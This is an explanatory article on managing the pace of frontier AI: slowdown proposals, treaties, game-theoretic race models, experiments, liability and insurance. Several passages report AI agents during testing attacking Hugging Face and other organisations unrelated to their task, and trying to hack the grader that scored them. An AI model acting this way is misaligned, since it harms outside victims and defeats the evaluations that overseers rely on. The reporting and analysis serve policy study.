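# Coordinated slowdown or market competition: two ways of managing frontier AI development

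## Two ways of managing the pace of frontier AI

Frontier AI means AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. During 2026 these companies, their employees and several governments began to argue in public about how fast the models should improve. One approach is a coordinated slowdown, in which several developers or states agree to advance capabilities more slowly than each could alone. The other leaves the pace to competition between firms and rivalry between states. Its defenders argue that the need to keep customers will make firms take enough care over safety, or that an agreed slowdown would let a rival take the lead. Many positions combine the two approaches. For example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, wants a legal limit on the pace of some AI research and also wants the United States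 to stay ahead of China.

### Who sets the pace

Only a few organisations can advance the frontier. In the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei describes the US companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to his plans, gives his estimate that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This lead is the number of months a follower would need, at its current speed, to reach the leader's present capability. Amodei has a stake in both estimates, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier and its own delays look more generous if the race is close.

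All of these companies depend on advanced chips, many of them from the US firm Nvidia, so whoever controls the chip supply can influence the pace of AI development. The main way to do this is through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to another country. In late 2026 Congress was considering three bills to tighten these controls, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Anthropic and OpenAI backed all three. Both would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, while Nvidia would lose sales.

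The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have not asked their developers to slow down. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), President Donald Trump treats AI as a contest with China that the United States must win with as little regulation as possible, while China pursues its own form of AI governance.

### Why pace became a policy question

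For most of the field's history, people did the research that improved the next model, but developers now give a growing share of that work to AI models. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, and in its full form no human takes part. The worry is that each successor will be better at writing code and running experiments and will do more of this work for the next model, so that the time between generations shrinks. People would still need as much time to examine each new model.

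The industry has reached a partial version of this loop. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems. This is a weak measure of acceleration, because a company can write far more code without finding better ideas any faster. Amodei says that today's AI cannot manage the full loop but may be able to in the near future. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, takes a similar view. In a letter that The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute judged that the prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months". It believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee them. The institute's judgment is more useful here than the developers' because it sells no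 models.

An accident in July 2026 illustrated the concern. Between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of a large group of agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools), some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. Amodei (2026) cited the investigation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describing a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. He granted that the economic damage was minimal but argued that a more capable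 swarm with the same faults could, within six to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei's company competes with OpenAI, but he admitted that it had had similar, milder incidents.

Public opinion moved as well. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

### Pausing and pacing

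A pause is a complete stop to a defined activity, such as training models above some level, for a fixed or open-ended period. Pacing slows capability gains without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes pacing and rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first during a pause, that the benefits of powerful AI are large, and that careful developers can build it safely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a full stop. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, AI that exceeds human capabilities, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

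Pausing and pacing are less distinct in practice than in rhetoric. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. This is a pause by the definition above, though a short one by one company on one activity, and a policy of pacing may consist of many such pauses.

Suppose US and Chinese developers would otherwise advance at equal speed, with the Americans ahead by L months. If the Americans slow to a fraction r of that speed and the Chinese carry on, the gap closes after L / (1 − r) months. A nine-month lead therefore lasts nine months under a full stop (r = 0) and eighteen at half speed. In both cases, US capability is nine months behind where it would otherwise have been when the two draw level, because (1 − r) × L / (1 − r) = L. Compared with a full stop, pacing gives researchers more calendar time with successively stronger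 models but the same total delay.

Amodei accepts this limit. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. He also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By his own estimate of the lead, US developers could gain at most one year by slowing down without China. This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed when the Americans slow. If they learn much from American models and papers, they would slow too, and the lead would last longer.

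### From a single company's delay to a treaty

A developer that delays unilaterally needs nobody's consent and can act at once, but it bears all the losses itself and can reverse the decision on its own. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to do this without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit the companies they bind.

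An agreement between firms spreads the burden, but it also tempts each firm to defect, meaning to break the agreement, openly or secretly, while others keep it. The firms therefore need verification, a way to check on one another. Amodei suggests embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Competition law may restrict what rivals can agree to, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). So far, firms have produced voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law or contract enforces. These include an accord that their chiefs signed with Trump in September.

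National law binds companies that would never have volunteered, and governments can penalize violations. But it applies only within a country's borders, and someone has to administer it. The US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

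An international treaty could bind both leading states, but no authority above them could enforce it. Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks an agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. His idea for the speed limit draws on Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a looser agreement among the G20 economies, called the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists human control, disclosure of risks and independent checks among the compact's aims. Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027, which is a long time away given the current pace of AI development.

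### Coordination without an agreement

Markets also bring rivals' behaviour into line without a signed agreement, partly through imitation. Amodei tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own recollection, and it concerns practices that job candidates can see. Customers can exert similar pressure by leaving a supplier whose product fails them, and liability, the duty to pay for harm caused, gives every firm a reason to take care before anyone is hurt. Neither yet works in AI as it does in aviation. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told ABC News that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

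Rival states can restrain each other through deterrence, where each avoids a step because it expects the other to respond in kind. This too requires no treaty, but each side must be able to see what the other is doing.

None of these channels sets a pace for development, and firms may copy a rival's haste along with its safety practices. Amodei concedes that his race works best when the company setting the example is ahead, and that being ahead accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better conduct, and that its best conduct is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right about its conduct, imitation would spread inadequate practices.

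### Calls for a slowdown, 2023 to December 2026

- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading developers carried on. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because models that could barely act or deceive had little to teach anyone about controlling stronger ones.
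- **October 2025.** The same institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Signatories now wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and strong public support for going ahead. A condition had replaced the fixed term.
- **July 2026.** In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down, and did not call for its immediate use. Each company and country, they wrote, was under intense pressure not to slow unilaterally. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so this was no revolt from below.
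- **12 September 2026.** Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk endorsed it within about an hour, Altman at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. Hassabis added that the details needed "working through".
- **30 November 2026.** Amodei proposed legislation that includes a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next. Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Burnham made his G20 proposal the same day, and Hassabis endorsed it.

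Pressure to restrict AI development grew in the first days of December but produced no rules. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Sanders called for treating AI development as a national emergency, and a new group named Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that, as of 4 December, several bills were circulating in Congress without a consensus on their core ideas. Democrats, who take control of Congress in 2027, intend to legislate, but Trump remains opposed to anything that might hinder the industry.

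### What the comparison turns on

One way to compare a slowdown with competition is to ask which lowers the risk of accidents. A slowdown helps only if researchers use the added months to build better safeguards. The AI Security Institute sees no reliable evidence that current techniques will be adequate for much stronger models, which is a reason to want more time but also suggests that more time may not be enough. It is also uncertain whether competition would lower the risk, because customers and courts may not be able to punish careless developers before the damage is too large to repair.

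A mechanism that prevents accidents could still concentrate power. OpenAI, which profits from an open market, says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Sacks objects that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules while makers of small custom models cannot. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, asks who would oversee officials who could shut down a developer. But an unrestrained race could also concentrate power, because if recursive self-improvement works as its proponents expect, a lead of a few months could become very hard to close.

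Amodei now holds that only law can ensure that every company complies, but a US law would not bind Chinese developers. A comparison of the arrangements therefore also has to cover how each would be enforced: who could detect a breach, how soon, and what they could do about it before the developer in breach pulled ahead.

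## Why competing developers may cut safety: models of an AI race

A developer can prefer a slower, safer race and still hurry, because slowing down alone mostly helps its rivals. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that reasoning holds and what would change it. The models leave out almost everything about real companies, so their percentages are illustrative and have no value as forecasts. The models help identify which facts matter, such as how many developers are racing, how much each minds losing and how far ahead the leader is.

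### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later researchers have built on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. The outcome then depends only on that team's safety level. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

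Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, teams differ so much in skill that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The equilibrium is a safety level s that no team wants to depart from if all the others choose it. When all n teams choose s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety slightly, by ε.

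- It overtakes its strongest rival if that rival was ahead by less than ε, which has probability ε/μ. Winning in the rival's place is worth s − s(1 − e) = s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The team loses ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ / (n·e)

with s = 1 whenever the formula gives more than 1. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues report.

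With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2 and the chance is 80%. The cuts give no team an advantage, because all teams give up the same amount of safety and the most capable one wins, just as it would have if everyone had been perfectly safe. Halving the enmity to e = 0.5 would double the five teams' safety level to 0.4. A windfall clause, an advance promise to share the winnings, is one way to reduce enmity, because a team that expects a share has less to fear from losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines this idea with an extended version of the model.

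If an authority enforces a minimum safety level of 0.8, every team settles at that minimum, because each would still like to cut further. The chance of disaster falls to 20%, whether there are two teams or five, and each team wins as often as before. At e = 1, a team's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level. This rises from 0.25 to 0.40 with two teams and from 0.04 to 0.16 with five. Entirely selfish developers would therefore have a reason to ask for a rule that binds them all, so a developer's support for regulation does not prove David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, though the charge may still be right about particular rules.

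The temptation to cheat on such a rule grows with the number of teams. With two teams, one that secretly went below the minimum while the other kept to it would do best with a safety level of about 0.69, which would raise its payoff only from 0.40 to 0.42. With five teams, a lone cheater would do best with a level of 0.5. It would then win half the time instead of a fifth, and its payoff would rise from 0.16 to 0.25.

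Even without a common rule, one team's binding commitment can help when few teams are racing. If one of two teams commits to a safety level of 0.8 and the other knows this, the other's best reply is 0.69, up from 0.5. The other team now expects to win more often, so it has more to lose from a disaster. The committed team wins only 39% of the time, but the race is so much safer that its payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.31. With five teams, the same commitment leaves the committed team with less than a 1% chance of winning, while the other four stay at a safety level of about 0.25.

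Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that the number of competitors matters. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each firm, but they race anyway because a firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival.

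The effect of restricting computing power depends on the same threshold. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk from AGI when there are few firms and raises it when there are many, so a restriction could increase the risk when there are few. If a company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A delay that the company can reverse on its own may not convince them.

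### What rivals know about one another

Governments and researchers often ask developers to be more open. Armstrong and his co-authors found that openness about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They compared the case in which nobody knows any capability with two others: each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

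| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability. When they know every team's capability, the leader's lead limits how much care it takes. Let Δ be the difference in capability between the top two teams. To catch up, the second team must choose a safety level Δ below the leader's. This is worth doing only if s − Δ, the value of winning at that lower level, exceeds s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore deter a challenge with any safety level up to Δ/e. At e = 1, a leader that is ahead by a tenth of the whole range can deter a challenge only if its safety level is no higher than 0.1. This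 is a bleak result if US developers really are just a few months apart.

Whether private or public knowledge of capabilities is safer depends on the model's parameters. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if another strong team is close behind. At e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams run a 33% risk with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. With the lower enmity in the table, public knowledge is safer.

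Emery-Xu, Park and Trager revisited how knowledge of rivals' capabilities affects risk, this time in races between states, in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). A state that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to keep up, and a state that discovers it is far behind may give up. They found that public information is usually less risky than private information, except when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Both models deal only with knowledge of capabilities, so neither result is an argument against evaluators also reporting on rivals' safety precautions.

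### When a promise is enough

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither defects than if both do. In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, shows how an AI race can be either of these games. Two developers choose between pausing and building superintelligence. If both pause, each gets 0. A developer that builds alone wins with probability 1 − p and causes a disaster for both with probability p. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the danger is the same. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9. With p = 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

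| p = 5% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| **A builds** | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

If B promises to pause and A believes it, A still does better by building, because its payoff is 0.50 rather than 0. B is in the same position, so both have a reason to break their promises even if they made them in good faith. A penalty of more than 0.50 for building would solve the problem, and so might repeated dealings in which each could punish the other later.

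With p = 20%, the same assumptions produce a stag hunt:

| p = 20% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.60, −1.00 |
| **A builds** | −1.00, −2.60 | −1.80, −1.80 |

Building alone is now worse for A than a joint pause, so A wants to pause if it trusts B. If A does not trust B, it still prefers to build, because −1.80 is better than −2.60. Two developers who would both rather pause can therefore race because each fears the other will build, and believable promises to pause would remove that fear.

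The game changes at the point where building alone has an expected payoff of zero. If winning is worth W and a disaster means a loss of D, this happens at p = W/(W + D), which is 10% here. Above that point, A should pause if it thinks the probability that B will pause is greater than (1 − p)/(9p) with these payoffs. This threshold is 44% when p is 20%, rises to 81% when p is 12%, and approaches 100% as p falls towards 10%. A promise alone may not create that much trust, because even a developer that intends to build benefits if its rival pauses. When p is 20%, it gets −1.00 instead of −1.80, so it has reason to make the same promise as an honest developer. Verification therefore matters even when each developer would prefer to pause if the other did.

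The post's author thinks that developers' views of the danger make cooperation possible, and points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. But cooperation requires them to agree about the danger. If A believes that p is 20% and B believes it is 5%, B will build regardless of what A does. A can foresee this and will build too. Evidence that convinces the less worried developer could therefore do more for an agreement than further promises. Developers may also value the outcomes differently. A commenter on the post objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing could value winning far more highly than the author assumes.

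Real developers can also choose speeds between a full stop and full speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances in the background. The danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater or the firms are more patient.

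### When rules and pledges help

A slowdown's costs outweigh its benefits in some races. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts explored this in *To regulate or not* (2019) using evolutionary game theory, in which more profitable strategies spread because others copy them. In their model, companies compete over many rounds. A company that takes safety precautions pays for them and advances slowly. One that skips them moves faster and takes a larger share of the market, but customers may find out and abandon its product for that round.

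*Evolutionary game theory* (2023) divides the outcomes into three regions. In the first, safe conduct is best for everyone and spreads on its own. In the second, safe conduct is best for everyone but unsafe conduct spreads instead, so regulation can help. In the third, fast and unsafe innovation is better for everyone and spreads on its own, so regulation would only hold back useful products. A regulator has to know which region applies, and people disagree about which one applies to frontier AI.

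Penalizing every unsafe company would do harm in the third region. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han and his co-authors let companies choose whether to enter safety agreements with one another. If a company signs an agreement and then breaks it, its partners or an institution punish it. The researchers found that this arrangement promotes the best outcome for everyone in all the cases they studied.

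The agreement is voluntary only in the sense that companies in the model can choose whether to sign. Once they sign, it binds them. The finding therefore supports enforceable contracts more than the public pledges that AI developers have made so far. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), regulation is also less necessary in an industry where some participants have many more connections and much more influence than others.

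### Leaders and followers

In the public-information version of Armstrong's model, a large lead makes the leader safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a more complicated pattern in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states race to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology. In each period, a state can use the technology at once or wait and perhaps learn more. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that fully masters the technology can use it without danger.

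The most dangerous follower is one that is still behind but good enough to have a chance of winning. A follower that is far behind waits, because it has little chance even if it cuts safety. One that is closer, and that would hate to lose, may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it may become more careful again, because it can now get the same performance with less risk. The leader may respond to a dangerous follower by taking more risks itself, to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster.

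A slowdown that leaves out a competitor could make the race more or less safe. It could bring a competitor that had no chance of winning close enough to start taking risks with safety, or it could let one that was already taking such risks catch up and become more cautious. Stafford and his co-authors advise against trying to control the gap as a first resort, and suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, more enmity never makes the race safer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a trade in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides benefit more from keeping the bargain than from breaking it, so it needs no outside enforcer.

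### Experiments and wargames

Theorists usually assume that players calculate correctly. To see how people actually choose, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

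The winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to their share of Unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table gives the expected points of a player who makes the same choice in every round, and the share of participants' choices after the first round that were Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices |
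|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 56% |

At 10%, playing Unsafe is better whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, but participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk in a separate gambling task would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

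The rules may explain part of this. Participants could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, and a single Unsafe round was enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe. In a nine-round game at the 90% level, that one round carried only a 10% risk of losing everything and raised the expected score from 59 to about 99. Participants therefore had some incentive to defect at every risk level, even where always playing Unsafe was a terrible strategy. They could see each other's moves but had no way to make promises.

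The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In one analysis, an opponent's Unsafe move more than doubled the odds that a participant would play Unsafe in the next round. This effect was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in the kind of analysis they had planned in advance. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Participants who were behind played Unsafe more often after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, but the result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, those who were behind were slightly less likely to play it again. Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, though the researchers are open about their failed predictions.

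*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in the same game. The models used more extreme strategies than the human participants, so they may be poor substitutes for people in this kind of research.

Wargames offer less control but more realism. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. The games were played between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours. Races usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Cooperation usually needed a government to step in. Even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety, teams struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Players often stole rivals'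 research secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

These findings come from the recollections of three senior facilitators, not from counts of what players did. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and players who expect a race may create one. The game is useful for identifying ways an agreement could fail, but it cannot show how often agreements would fail.

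### One winner, a fixed price for safety and no second chance

Armstrong's model has a single winner. In Intelligence Rising, however, several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and today's frontier developers sell competing products side by side. If second place is also valuable, a team has less reason to cut safety to finish first. But the losers' AI can also cause disasters. If two teams each released an AI with a safety level of 0.5, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 75%, compared with 50% when only the winner counts. According to the LessWrong post, this could strengthen the case for stopping. If a loser's AI can also be fatal, and the danger is high enough, pausing becomes the best choice even when the other side builds.

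Armstrong's model also assumes a fixed trade-off, in which each unit of safety means giving up one unit of capability. Research could reduce the capability lost, but developers may respond by taking other risks. In one example from Stafford and his co-authors, with fairly low enmity, both states hold back their most powerful available technology when each use carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. If safety research brings the risk below about 17%, both use the technology immediately, and the total danger can rise. Large enough improvements do reduce the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress favours pacing, but racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

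In most of these models, a disaster ends the game and nobody learns from smaller accidents. Real developers have had warnings, including the Hugging Face attack. An accident that raised every developer's estimate of p from 5% to 20% would turn the prisoner's dilemma above into a stag hunt, in which a joint pause is possible without penalties. But developers would all have to draw the same lesson from the accident and have time to act on it. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that, under standard investment theory, high uncertainty is a reason to wait. In Tan's model of the race to AGI, a rival can win while a developer waits, which is offered as the reason the United States and China are investing faster while acknowledging that the result could be a global catastrophe.

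## How market competition can reward safety, and where it fails

Most models of an AI race leave out the people and companies a developer deals with. Employees can quit, customers can switch suppliers, victims can sue, and insurers and auditors can refuse to vouch for the company. Any of them can penalize a developer for carelessness before a government acts, if they can see the danger and have a reason to care about it.

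### Recruits and customers

Amodei's "Race to the Top" starts with hiring. Rivals copy the practices that attract recruits to Anthropic. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He does not use the phrase to mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He also thinks a company in second place can set an example, though a less powerful one.

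If a safety practice helps one lab recruit researchers, rivals have reason to copy it only if candidates can see the practice and are scarce enough that losing them hurts. Rivals must also value the recruits more than what they would give up by adopting the practice. Publishing safety research might meet that condition. Giving up months of a lead is much harder to justify as a way to recruit, especially if the same researchers want to work on the best models.

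Zvi Mowshowitz sees a problem with the hiring signal. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for, so the companies that lose them may overestimate how much recruits care about it. He thinks the effect is usually good, though he also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira is harsher, saying that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Amodei claims that the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic. Stories about recruits cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody can observe what the industry would have been like otherwise.

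Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of a safety practice spreading between competitors. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By early December, Mowshowitz judged that the developers were doing some good by letting evaluators in but were not giving them the same access as employees. He wrote that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. Competition helped spread the commitment, but it also gave both companies a reason to limit the evaluators' access.

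Customers are a less promising source of pressure for safety. In September, executives and IT managers were spending a lot of time comparing the prices and capabilities of new models, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese portal 凤凰网 in *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, said developers were competing for a share of users' budgets and kept reminding users that they were innovating at least as fast as their rivals.

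Customers pay for safety when it makes a product more reliable. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz wrote that he still mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 because OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, though more intelligent, had become less useful in many ways. Choices like his penalize a developer whose model messes up its users' work. They do much less to penalize a developer whose agents break into a stranger's computers during a test, because the customer loses nothing.

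Bad publicity can fill some of that gap if the public finds out. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the year's incidents. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Nine days later, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta had its own case on 5 August. One company's disclosure may have encouraged the next. However, Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

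### Liability and insurance

Liability gives outsiders a way to make a developer pay for harm it causes. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with a new AI law. He also argues that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, because "the incentives do not line up".

Liability gives a developer too little incentive to prevent the largest accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an accident would cause $10 trillion in harm and the developer could pay at most $1 trillion. A precaution that lowers the probability of the accident by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion to society, but only $10 billion to a developer that must pay for any accident. Private investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each in September, but a disaster would probably destroy much of that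 value before any victim could collect it.

The fault-based rule that Amodei favours does somewhat better. A developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the entire expected bill. If the original risk was 2%, the precaution is worth $20 billion to the developer, still far below its value to society. A court would also have to decide what reasonable care meant for a technology this new. It would probably look at what other developers did, and could find that a developer had acted reasonably in rushing if all the others were rushing too.

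Victims also have to know whom to sue. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some might never have found out on their own. When agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research group Transluce saw tactics consistent with those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. In the worst case, people would lose control of AI permanently, and there might be no court left to hear a claim.

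Insurance could turn the risk of a lawsuit years away into a premium that developers pay every year. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. To do this, it must be able to tell careful developers from careless ones, because charging them all the same premium would make carelessness less expensive than it is without insurance.

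Insurers also depend on their customers not all having losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses using AI, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, it should expect to pay about $100 million and will rarely pay more than $200 million. But if every business uses the same model and one flaw can hit them all, the insurer instead has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The average annual loss is the same, but a single bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

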